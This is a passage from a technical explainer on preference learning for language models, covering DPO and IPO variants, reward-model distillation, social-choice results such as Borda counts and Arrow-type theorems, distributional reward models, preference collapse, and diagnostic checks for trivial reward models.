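where A is the preferred answer and Pal and colleagues set α between 5 and 500. With α = 5, the adjusted value in the earlier example, where A fell from 30% to 3%, is 2.3 − 11.5 = −9.2, and at β = 0.1 the loss rises from 0.693 to 1.26 instead of falling to 0.585. The model does better by keeping A at 30% or more.

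The extra term disappears once A is at least as likely as before, and ρ can then grow without limit as C's probability goes to zero. DPO-Positive therefore addresses the loss of probability to outside answers but not the infinite ratio on one-sided pairs.

Fisch and colleagues start with the infinite ratio. They bring back the reward model and train the language model to reproduce its leads, by minimizing

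(r(A) − r(C) − βρ)².

Fisch and colleagues call this reward model distillation. If the reward model puts A ahead by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the target for ρ is 5. A lead of 3 gives a target of 30. Each pair therefore gets its own finite target, which removes IPO's main limitation. The pairs also don't need labels from readers, since the reward model can score any two answers. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible answer, the best policy is the one that maximizes the RLHF objective.

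Any finite reward model gives finite ratios, but they can still be enormous if the model is overfitted. Distillation on a limited set of pairs also shares a weakness with DPO and IPO, because it matches ratios without constraining each pair's total probability.

Their second addition addresses that weakness by penalizing KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with its arguments reversed. The usual divergence weights each answer by its probability under the new model, so an answer that the new model almost never gives hardly counts. The reversed one uses the probabilities under the reference model as weights. If A falls from 30% to 0.003% and C from 10% to 0.0001%, and the rest keep their proportions, the usual divergence is 0.51 and the reversed one is 3.6. As A and C fall further towards zero, the usual divergence never exceeds 0.51, while the reversed one grows without limit.

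In the main experiment, Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on misleading data. They labelled pairs of summaries of Reddit posts with a reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth, then chose training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The true reward tended to favour longer summaries, so the sets in which shorter ones usually won were the hard cases. When longer summaries won half the time or less, all three distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO. The best was usually an ensemble of five reward models trained on data with different length biases. Adding the reversed penalty to ordinary DPO gave no benefit over distillation.

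On a dataset of helpful dialogues without an artificial bias, the ensemble method did slightly better than DPO. An AI judge preferred its answers to those of the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. These tests measured the quality of the models' answers, so they don't directly show whether the preferred answers in the training data kept their probability.

In 2024, Amini and colleagues proposed another way to vary the target, by giving DPO a margin that differs from pair to pair. Richardson and colleagues write this margin as an offset subtracted from ρ. Like a margin in a reward model, it sets no upper limit on the lead.

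### Reading a loss as a truth table

Richardson and colleagues ask what each loss would mean as a statement in logic. They treat "the preferred answer is valid" and "the rejected answer is valid" as two statements that can each be true or false, where an answer is valid, roughly, if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Four combinations are possible, and a loss can count each one as a success, a failure, both or neither:

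| Preferred valid? | Rejected valid? | Plain implication | CPO | ORPO | Cross-entropy with unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Success | Both | Excluded | Failure |
| Yes | No | Success | Success | Success | Success |
| No | Yes | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| No | No | Success | Excluded | Excluded | Failure |

The plain implication is "if the rejected answer is valid, so is the preferred one". CPO is DPO without a reference model, and ORPO compares the two answers' odds instead of their probabilities. Cross-entropy with unlikelihood rewards the model for making the preferred answer likely and the rejected one unlikely. The table leaves out the extra cross-entropy terms that developers usually add to CPO and ORPO.

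Weighting the rows turns a column into a loss. If the preferred answer has probability P and the rejected one Q, the four rows have weights PQ, P(1 − Q), (1 − P)Q and (1 − P)(1 − Q). The loss is −log(S/(S + F)), where S is the total weight of the successes and F is that of the failures. For CPO, S is PQ + P(1 − Q) = P and F is PQ + (1 − P)Q = Q, so the loss depends only on the ratio P/Q.

Richardson and colleagues call the underlying representation a preference structure. It consists of a core statement, a rule for which rows to exclude, and a rule for which rows to count on both sides. CPO, ORPO and the plain implication share a core statement and differ only in the other two parts. DPO's table has 16 rows because it also includes the validity of both answers under the reference model. DPO excludes the four rows in which neither answer is valid under the trained model. Each row can count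 in four ways, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible losses of this kind.

The bottom row of the table is the one where both answers have become improbable. Its effect is easiest to see by starting with 30% for the preferred answer and 10% for the rejected one, then dividing both by 100, or moving them to 3% and 0.1%:

| Loss | 30% and 10% | 0.3% and 0.1% | 3% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
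| Plain implication | 0.073 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| CPO | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.033 |
| ORPO | 0.231 | 0.287 | 0.032 |
| Cross-entropy with unlikelihood | 1.31 | 5.81 | 3.51 |

Under the plain implication, a model can lower its loss by making both answers improbable, without preferring the right one more strongly. This doesn't change the CPO loss, but a small improvement in the ratio of the answers' probabilities can lower it, however much probability both answers lose. Only the last loss rises in both cases.

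Richardson and colleagues suggest only that shortcuts such as leaving out the bottom row could help explain likelihood displacement. Concluding that the omission causes it would be an inference. The table lists which outcomes a loss allows, while the experiments on single tokens show that the geometry of a model's vectors determines where the probability goes.

They trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on several of these losses. The plain implication drove the probabilities of both answers towards zero on training and test data, as expected from the table. A reward model scored the resulting model's answers at least as high as those of the CPO model in 46.0% of cases. A variant that counts "both valid" as a success and excludes "neither valid" reached 52.0%. Ties count in favour of the new loss in this comparison, so 52.0% doesn't show that the variant was better than CPO.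 The results also varied by type of prompt, with the plain implication scoring 52.1% on questions with false premises and between 44.8% and 46.2% elsewhere.

### Rankings that training leaves uncorrected

Even when nothing diverges, a trained model may give the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one, because ρ measures improvement over the reference model rather than the order of the two probabilities. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) studies ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model's own probabilities are in the right order.

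Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely as the preferred one. IPO with a target of 1/(2τ) = 5 reduces this ratio to e³, or about 20. The loss is then zero, although the rejected answer is still more likely. IPO corrects every pair only if 1/(2τ) is larger than the reference model's largest log-probability gap in favor of a rejected answer. These gaps can be large because log probabilities add up over an answer's tokens. If each token of a 100-token preferred answer is 0.4 lower in log probability than the matching token of an equally long rejected answer, the gap is 40. A τ small enough to correct it would also multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by more than e⁴⁰ in every other pair.

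DPO has no target, so training for long enough would eventually correct any pair it can fit. But with β = 0.1, correcting a bias of 8 requires the loss on that pair to fall below 0.371, and correcting a bias of 40 requires it to fall below 0.018. At the start of training, ρ is zero for every pair, so the gradient of the loss with respect to ρ is the same whether or not a pair is already in the right order. A low average loss can therefore come mostly from widening gaps that were already correct. Stopping early leaves many pairs in the wrong order, but training longer moves the model closer to the infinite ratios.

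A policy can put a pair in the wrong order even when training has succeeded. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β), so a common answer can rightly stay more likely than a slightly better but unusual one. Someone who needs a ranking can compare answers by ρ instead of by probability, as DPO's derivation suggests. In the IPO example above, ρ is 5 and ranks the pair correctly, although the model still writes the rejected answer more often.

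### Training again on the model's own answers

Developers often repeat preference training, collecting comparisons between answers that the latest model has written. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses IPO in this setting, because its best policy has an explicit formula that separates the effect of the sampled answers from that of the reference model:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/τ),

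where w(y) is the average chance that y beats an answer drawn from the sampling distribution.

With more than two answers, the choice of sample can change which answer the model favors. Suppose readers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 95%, and the reference model gives all three the same probability. If each answer makes up a third of the sample, B's average win rate is 61.7% and A's is 56.7%, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as 50%. At τ = 0.1, B ends up 1.6 times as likely as A, although readers prefer A to B. If readers' preferences stay the same but C makes up only 10% of the sample and A and B 45% each, A's average win rate is 55.5% and B's is 50%, and A ends up 1.7 times as likely as B.

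Repeated training can also remove IPO's protection against extreme ratios, even though each round has a finite optimum. If two answers, A and B, start out equally likely, readers prefer A 60% of the time, and τ = 0.1, one round multiplies A's odds by e, which gives it 73% of their combined probability. If each new model becomes the reference model for the next round, A's odds grow by the same factor every round, and its share reaches 99.3% after five rounds and 99.995% after ten.

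If preferences form a cycle, the model never settles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, and each round draws both its sample and its reference from the latest model. The three average win rates always sum to 1.5, so multiplying the formula over the three answers shows that each round multiplies the product of their probabilities by exp(1.5/τ)/Z³, where Z is the average of exp(w/τ) over the model's own answers. Those answers have an average win rate of 50% against each other, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so Z is at least exp(0.5/τ). The product therefore falls in every round unless the three answers are exactly equally likely. It tends to zero, so in later rounds at least one answer has a probability close to zero. A single round that starts with equal probabilities and an even sample leaves all three equal.

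Keeping the original reference model in every round prevents this drift. Average win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the log ratio of two answers' probabilities under the best policy can differ from its value under the reference model by at most 1/τ, or 10 at τ = 0.1. The developer can still draw fresh comparisons from the latest model in each round.

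## What happens when the comparisons of people who disagree are merged

Developers often train a model on the pooled judgements of many people without including who made each judgement. Suppose half of the readers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every reader has firm preferences, but each pair splits 50/50 in the pooled data, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal and the model is trivial.

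Equal scores are the best single set of scores for this record, so better training can't help. Knowing who made each judgement would help, but pooling discards that information.

### Pooled scores follow the Borda count

Opposing preferences don't cancel exactly when the groups that hold them differ in size. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the model, such as who is judging or which instructions they received. The paper proves that when comparisons are pooled across hidden context, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting-rule term that here means an option's average chance of beating another option.

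The proof follows from the rule that the best scores make each option's expected wins equal its observed wins. If people compare every pair equally often, an option with score s has expected wins in proportion to

Σ_j σ(s − s_j),

counting a comparison of an option with itself as half a win. This sum increases with s, so the option with more wins always has the higher score. A ridge penalty adds another term that increases with s, which leaves the order unchanged.

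*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The table counts how many people prefer the colour in each row to the colour in each column:

| | Red | Blue | Green | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
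| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Three out of five people like blue best, so a majority prefers it to each of the other colours. But red wins the most comparisons overall and so gets the highest score. The fitted Bradley–Terry model gives red a 58% chance of beating blue, although only 40% of the people prefer red to blue.

If green weren't an option, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. The pooled ranking of red and blue therefore depends on whether green is an option, even though no individual's opinion of the two does.

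Borda counts also reward dishonest answers. If the three people who like blue best pretend to prefer green to red, red's total falls to 4 and green's rises to 5, so blue comes first with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators could influence a reward model in this way.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons and a model that can give each option any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a weighted sum of features can't implement the Borda count. Such a model can even rank one option above another when everyone prefers the second. A large neural network comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions, though it also shares features between options.

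### When pooling reverses the average

One natural way to merge people's preferences is to average how much each option is worth to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, except with some unusual distributions, pooled comparisons rank options in the same order as this average if people's deviations from it are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Ordinary random error can meet this condition, but disagreement between groups often doesn't.

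Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from families with high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students from poorer families. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing this information, and the other 20% gain 20 points. The average user gains 3.2 points, but in 80% of the comparisons users prefer the answer without the information, so the reward model gives the answer with it a lower score.

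If the poorer students instead gain only 2 points, users lose 0.4 points on average, but every comparison stays the same. No method that uses only these comparisons can distinguish the two cases, so none can always recover the order of the averages. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general.

The trouble can also arise when the majority agrees with the average. Suppose three people value blue at 10, red at 1 and green at 0, while two others value blue at 0, red at 2 and green at 1. The averages are 6 for blue, 1.4 for red and 0.4 for green. In every pair, the majority prefers the colour with the higher average, but pooling still ranks red first.

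This happens because the Borda count replaces each person's valuation of an option with a percentile, the share of options that the person likes less (counting ties as half). However badly a poor student needs a grant, it can't count for more than first place in her ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this isn't always a fault, since a method that gave full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

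### Majority cycles

Another way to merge people's preferences is to take a majority vote on each pair, but the majorities may form a cycle. Suppose a third of the readers rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called the Condorcet paradox. Unlike a cycle in one judge's answers, this cycle can't come from carelessness, because every reader has a consistent ranking.

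Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry scores are equal. Taking the transitive closure also ties all three answers. The merged model is again trivial, even though every reader has a strict ranking.

A cycle needs at least three options, so it can't arise when people compare only two answers to each prompt. If three people rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%. With a very large number of people, it rises only to about 8.8%.

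Cycles become much more likely as the number of answers grows. Xiao and colleagues, in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a proof that the chance of a cycle approaches 100% even with only three people. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) attributes the near-certainty of cycles to a growing number of annotators, but the 8.8% figure shows that adding annotators alone isn't enough. Real annotators agree more than random rankings do, so cycles are probably rarer in practice than these calculations suggest.

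### Wilson's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked which rules could turn any combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. He added two conditions. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. Under the weak Pareto principle, if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group. Arrow proved that with at least three options, every such rule follows the strict preferences of one person, called the dictator.

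It might seem that dropping the Pareto principle would allow more reasonable rules. Robert Wilson proved in 1972 that it doesn't. Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, state his result exactly. It still needs a weak condition called citizens' sovereignty, which forbids the rule from fixing a strict order between two options whatever people think. Only three kinds of rule then remain:

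- The group is always indifferent between all options.
- The group follows one person's strict preferences.
- The group follows the reverse of one person's strict preferences.

Mossel (2009) notes in *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* that this person's power is limited, because other people's preferences may still settle the pairs she considers tied.

Part of the proof shows how strong the independence condition is. Together with transitivity, it makes the group's ranking of one pair constrain its rankings of others. Suppose the group finds X at least as good as Y under one set of individual rankings, and Y at least as good as Z under another. We can construct a third set in which everyone ranks X and Y as in the first set and Y and Z as in the second. By independence, both group rankings still hold, so by transitivity the group finds X at least as good as Z.

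Without citizens' sovereignty, the same argument shows that the rule sorts the options into tiers whose order no one can change. Within any tier of three or more options, the rule again either ties all the options or follows one person's ranking or its reverse.

A rule that treats everyone alike can't have a dictator or an inverse dictator. If one person had that power, everyone would, which is impossible when their preferences conflict. The only other possibility under the theorem is universal indifference. A model must therefore be trivial if it satisfies anonymity, independence and citizens' sovereignty and produces a complete, transitive ranking for any set of opinions.

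Reward models avoid this result because they violate at least one of its conditions. Pooled Bradley–Terry scores violate independence. In the colour example, removing green reverses the order of red and blue. If one person ranks all the answers to a prompt, a model that reproduces her ranking makes her the dictator for that prompt, and someone else may be the dictator for the next prompt.

The data differ from Arrow's setting in other ways too. Most people compare only a few pairs, so no one has complete rankings to merge. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), citing Dai and Fleisig, adds that elections have a short list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous number of answers and changes as people give feedback. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) discusses how such differences affect what the classical theorems mean for reward learning. Wilson's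 theorem shows which combination of conditions a developer can't have, but because of these differences it doesn't prove that a reward model must be trivial.

### One dissenter among a thousand

We could instead require transitivity only for strict preferences, not for ties. Amartya Sen proved around 1970 that this leaves only one anonymous rule, if we keep independence and strengthen the Pareto principle. Under this Pareto-extension rule, the group strictly prefers one option to another if everyone finds it at least as good and someone finds it strictly better. Otherwise, the group is indifferent.

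If 999 people prefer A to B and one prefers B to A, the group is indifferent between them. An example with a thousand options shows why the 999 can't outvote the dissenter. Person 1 ranks the options in order from 1 to 1,000. Person 2 starts at option 2 and ends with option 1, person 3 starts at option 3 and ends with options 1 and 2, and so on. Each option then beats the next by 999 to 1, and option 1,000 beats option 1 by the same margin. If 999 votes were enough for a strict preference, the group's strict preferences would form a cycle. Sen's proof reaches the same conclusion with as few as three options.

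Ties under this rule can't be transitive. Suppose 999 readers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and one ranks them C, A, B. Everyone prefers A to B, so the group does too. The readers disagree about A and C, and about C and B, so the group ties both pairs. If ties were transitive, A would also tie with B, even though all 1,000 readers prefer A.

When people's preferences are strict, the Pareto-extension rule ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when somebody prefers it. Drawing an arrow in the comparison graph for every recorded win therefore applies this rule. Taking the transitive closure then makes the ties transitive, so all three answers end up tied because of the one dissenter.

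The rule is especially unsuitable for noisy data. If a thousand people prefer the same one of two answers and each has a 1% chance of pressing the wrong button, the chance that they all press the right one is about 1 in 23,000. A Bradley–Terry model would turn a record of 999 to 1 into a score difference of 6.9. If each pair is compared only once, every recorded verdict is unanimous, so the rule repeats the record, including any cycles.

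John Weymark showed in 1984 that if we keep full transitivity but allow the group's ranking to be incomplete, then under similar conditions the options on which people disagree are unranked instead of tied. This is more informative than the Pareto-extension rule, because a user who sees that two options are unranked knows to look further, while a user who sees a tie may conclude that either option will do.

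### When each pair has one judge

Xiao and colleagues argue that having only one person label each pair, as is usual, protects developers from some of these problems. They prove that if every pair has exactly one label and one answer beats all the others, reward learning ranks that answer first. If the labels form a complete order, reward learning recovers that order.

When each pair of answers has one label, an answer that beats all the others has the highest Borda count. With n answers, it has n − 1 wins, and every other answer has fewer because it lost to this one.

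However, the winner in this theorem is the answer that won the recorded comparisons, which may not be the answer that most people prefer. Suppose we label each pair in the colour example by asking one of the five people, drawn at random. Red always beats green and beats blue 40% of the time, so it comes first 40% of the time. Blue, the majority's favourite, comes first only 36% of the time, because it has to win two separate comparisons, each with a 60% chance. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three colours tie.

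A reward model also learns from similar comparisons on other prompts. These probably act like repeated labels for the same pair, so the model would again rank responses by Borda count where the same disagreement recurs across prompts.

For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice. The fitted scores then rank the options by how many others each one beats, which is Copeland's voting rule. Blue gets 2 wins, red 1 and green 0, so blue comes first. The method needs many more labels, and it treats a 51% majority like a unanimous vote. If the majority choices among three options form a cycle, the scores are still equal.

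### Keeping the cycle

Pairwise preference models, which take two answers at a time instead of scoring each one, can represent a cycle. Makhijani and Ugander describe several, including Blade-Chest. In its simplest version, each option is a point on a circle, and the log odds that X beats Y are the sine of the angle from X to Y. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Larger versions give every option more coordinates, but with only a few coordinates they predict results only slightly better than Bradley–Terry.

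In the model Makhijani and Ugander propose, each option has several attributes, and the winner is the option that is better on most of them after noise is added. With three attributes, the model can reproduce any win rates among three options.

Nash learning from human feedback uses a game to decide what a language model should write when no answer is best. Two policies each write an answer, and people choose the better one. A policy is at equilibrium if no other policy beats it more than half the time.

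In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. The same is true when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two thirds. If an opponent gives the answers with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C, the chance that A wins is

1/2 + (p_B − p_C)/6.

This is more than half if the opponent gives B more often than C. Corresponding conditions hold for B and C, so the opponent can avoid being exploited only by giving each response equally often.

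A trivial reward model would also lead to a uniform policy if the reference model were uniform, so it is hard to tell apart from the pairwise model by output alone. But the pairwise model still records that two thirds of people prefer A to B. If C becomes unavailable, its equilibrium policy always gives A, while the trivial model still scores A and B equally.

The equilibrium isn't uniform when some majorities are larger than others. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, the equilibrium gives C a probability of two thirds and A and B one sixth each. Bradley–Terry scores would rank A first, because its large win over B outweighs its narrow loss to C.

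*Jackpot!* proposes a closely related rule from voting theory, the maximal lottery. Both methods always choose an option that beats every other by majority, if there is one. In the colour example, they always answer "blue". This fixes the Borda count's mistake, but it never gives the other two people the colour they prefer.

### Keeping the disagreement

Another approach is to keep people's differences in the model by fitting separate scores for each judge or group, if the developer knows who they are. The two camps that rank the answers A, B, C and C, B, A then get opposite sets of scores, and neither set is trivial. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists personalization and MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to help the group that does worst, among methods that make the rule for combining people's preferences explicit. It cautions that some of this work isn't yet settled practice.

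When nobody has recorded the groups, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a distribution of scores for each answer, for example by fitting a mean and a variance. Suppose everyone prefers a good answer to a bad one, but half of people like a controversial answer better than both and half like it less than both. A model with a single score per answer would put the controversial answer in the middle and predict that it usually loses to the good one and beats the bad one. Giving the controversial answer a large variance lets the model predict close to the true 50% in both cases.

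If people compare only two options and split evenly, the variance can't reveal whether either option is controversial, because equal means predict 50% whatever the variances are. The model needs comparisons with other options to detect a controversial one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. They hid this distinction from the combined models, then measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots (jailbreaks). They also measured accuracy on ordinary comparisons of helpfulness:

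| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

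The categorical model gives a probability to each of several possible scores. The cautious versions judge an answer by a score near the bottom of its distribution, so an answer that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other does badly. Both models preferred harmful answers more often than the single-score model did until the researchers added this caution, so using distributions was not an improvement by itself.

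The distributions also showed that the combined data mixed different standards. In the version with means and variances, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpful data and 77% for the harmless data, but only 53% for the two together.

### A policy that serves only the majority

Disagreement can also disappear after a reward model has measured it correctly. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to C. An accurate reward model gives A a slightly higher score, but a policy that maximizes the score always writes A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. It is the opposite of cancellation because it exaggerates a small difference between options.

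The usual KL penalty prevents complete collapse, but it makes the result depend on the reference model. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over C by exp((r(A) − r(C))/β). If 60% of people prefer A, the share of A among the two answers is:

| Reference model's share for A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

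The policy matches people's preferences only in the cell where β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers the same probability. A smaller β exaggerates the majority's preference. A reference model that strongly favours the minority's answer can make that answer dominate, so collapse doesn't always favour the majority.

In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model often assigned one of two random answers nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that this is due to differences in length, since each additional token lowers an answer's probability. This makes the evidence harder to interpret. Many texts can express the same opinion, so a ratio of 99 to 1 between two texts doesn't mean that the model's answers express one opinion 99% of the time.

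Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a different regularizer R(π), chosen so that each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r). For an answer with probability π, maximizing the average of r + R(π) requires

r + R(π) + πR′(π) = constant.

Matching people's preferences means that r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating gives

πR″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0.

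The solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the best policy. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which is larger when the probability is more spread out.

Rewarding entropy can push a model toward gibberish, because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless. With the new regularizer, OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, and at this level the model no longer produced readable sentences. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

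They measured the remaining mismatch as the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's. With β = 1, it fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Llama's perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and its answers became more than twice as long on average. This measure compares the policy with the reward model, so it doesn't show whether the policy matches the preferences of actual people.

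Matching the reward model doesn't always mean matching people's preferences. In the colour example, the pooled scores give red a probability of 51%, blue 38% and green 11%, although 60% of people like blue best and nobody likes green best. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* proposes the stricter goal of dividing people into groups whose preferences each fit a Bradley–Terry model, then averaging the groups' distributions, weighted by size. A simple approximation is to give each answer a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first, so red gets 40% and blue 60%. Most datasets don't contain enough information to do this.

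Such matching makes sense only for questions of taste or opinion, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. If 40% of people believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a chatbot shouldn't give that answer 40% of the time.

### Conflict within one person

One person can have conflicting preferences too. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person who has several priorities and no fixed way of trading them off. In their trolley-problem examples, someone must choose which of two groups to save from a runaway trolley. A person who wants to save as many lives as possible, but also to protect her family, may be unable to choose between saving a thousand strangers and saving her mother. She may also be unable to choose between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, but only because she doesn't care about either.

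If she has to pick one, the record doesn't show which of these situations she was in. She may answer at random, always follow the same priority, or favour whichever option comes first. If she answers at random, the options get equal fitted scores in both situations, as if the choice involving her mother didn't matter to her. The other two habits produce a clear ranking that she wouldn't endorse.

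Some priorities also concern a whole set of decisions, which no single comparison can capture. Suppose a hospital must choose between a patient from the north of a city and one from the south in each of a hundred similar cases. A woman wants each area to get half of the places but has no preference in any single case, so her answers would split evenly and produce equal scores for northern and southern patients. She would strongly object to a program that always chose the northern patient, but it would fit these scores as well as one that alternated. Flanigan and Si prove that the most extreme priorities of this kind do not affect comparisons of single cases at all, so a learner can't detect them even if it allows for them.

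Letting people answer "equal" or "cannot decide" solves only the problem of forced choices. "Equal" is evidence of a tie, while "cannot decide" leaves the pair unranked. Slightly improving one option can help show which answer applies. Someone who is indifferent will then choose the improved option, but someone torn between saving her mother and saving a thousand strangers will still be torn if the number of strangers rises to 1,001.

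"Can't decide" responses can also make learning faster. Suppose a program is estimating how many extra words a reader would accept in exchange for one more source. If she prefers the answer with the extra source when it is 200 words longer, the number is above 200, but it could be 250 or 2,000. If she can't decide, the number is probably close to 200.

Flanigan and Si tested this in simulations where each priority concerned one known feature. Forcing people to choose made learning much less accurate by some measures and slightly less accurate by others. Letting people report indecision substantially reduced the number of questions needed, even when a single button covered both conflict and indifference. The simulated people reported their indecision as the model assumed, so real people may give less useful answers, for example by pressing "cannot decide" to avoid a difficult question.

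## How to test a fitted preference model for triviality

A fitted model may give equal scores because the penalty used in fitting was too heavy, because two groups of readers with opposite preferences cancelled out, or because readers have no preference. A model that has learned only to measure length can still give widely spread scores. No single check distinguishes all of these cases, and the easiest checks need only the comparison data.

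### Before fitting

An analyst can first group the options linked by comparisons, ignoring the direction of the arrows in the comparison graph. If there is more than one group, the score differences between groups are undetermined. The analyst can then restore the directions and find the strongly connected groups to test Ford's condition for finite scores. Both searches take seconds, even on millions of comparisons.

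A graph can pass because of a single upset. Suppose ten equally good options have won 499 of 500 comparisons with ten others. The gap between the two sets is finite, about 6.2, but a second upset would have lowered it to 5.5.

If the model includes an advantage for the answer listed first, the estimate of that advantage needs its own check, and Butler and Whelan give a procedure for it. In the simplest set of comparisons that passes, the first-listed answer won in both orders for one pair, and the second-listed answer won in both orders for another.

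For a model that computes scores from features, the graph alone doesn't settle the matter, but a linear program does. Let z_i be the winner's features minus the loser's in comparison i, and choose weights w and numbers t_i to maximize

Σ t_i, subject to 0 ≤ t_i ≤ 1 and t_i ≤ w·z_i for every i.

The maximum is the number of comparisons whose fitted probability would approach 100%. In the earlier example, where citing a source won all 5 comparisons that tested it, the maximum is 5. A maximum of zero means there is no separation, though some weights may still be undetermined.

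Large networks can separate almost any data, so this program is mainly useful for linear models trained on a network's features. Even these are very flexible. If the features are in general position, a linear model has an even chance of perfectly fitting random labels on twice as many comparisons as it has features, or 8,192 comparisons for 4,096 features.

The last thing to collect before fitting is repeated judgements of the same pairs, which show how well any model could do. The rate at which two readers agree avoids a bias in the average size of the majority, which is too high when few people judge each pair. For example, if three readers pick at random, the majority averages 75%. If each reader picks the more popular answer with probability p, two readers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so they agree only 54.5% of the time when p is 65%.

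### Comparing the model with simple rivals

Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 comparisons out of training, and in every pair 65% of readers favour the same answer. The best possible log loss is then

−0.65 ln 0.65 − 0.35 ln 0.35 ≈ 0.647.

A constant model gets 0.693, so the whole range between knowing nothing and knowing everything is 0.046. A small gap is expected here and doesn't show that the model has collapsed. The table compares four models, assuming that each one's stated confidence matches its accuracy:

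| Model | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 0.693 |
| Fitted model | 54% | 0.690 |
| Length only | 60% | 0.673 |
| Best possible | 65% | 0.647 |

If a fitted model has 54% accuracy on 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 points. The model is therefore 2.5 standard errors above chance and has almost certainly learned something. But a rule that always picks the longer answer gets 60%, so the model is not useful for choosing answers.

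A preference model that is no more accurate than a length-only baseline could still have learned something besides length. The developer can check by measuring its accuracy on pairs of nearly equal length. If that is 50%, the same as guessing, the model adds nothing to a word count. Testing for other shortcuts, such as favoring bold text, requires separate baselines.

The figure of 0.647 applies only if every pair is equally divisive. If readers agree completely on 30% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, the best accuracy is still 65%, but the best log loss is 0.485. A model with a loss of 0.647 would then have missed most of what it could learn.

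Log loss also detects overconfidence, which accuracy can't. A model that orders every pair correctly but always gives its choice a 90% probability has the best possible accuracy in the example and a log loss of 0.874, worse than the constant model. Multiplying its scores by 0.28 lowers the loss to 0.647. Fitting such a multiplier on separate data is also a useful check. A value near zero means that the score differences carry almost no information, while a value well above 1 suggests that a penalty has shrunk them. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns that people who look only at benchmark accuracy may overlook such calibration problems.

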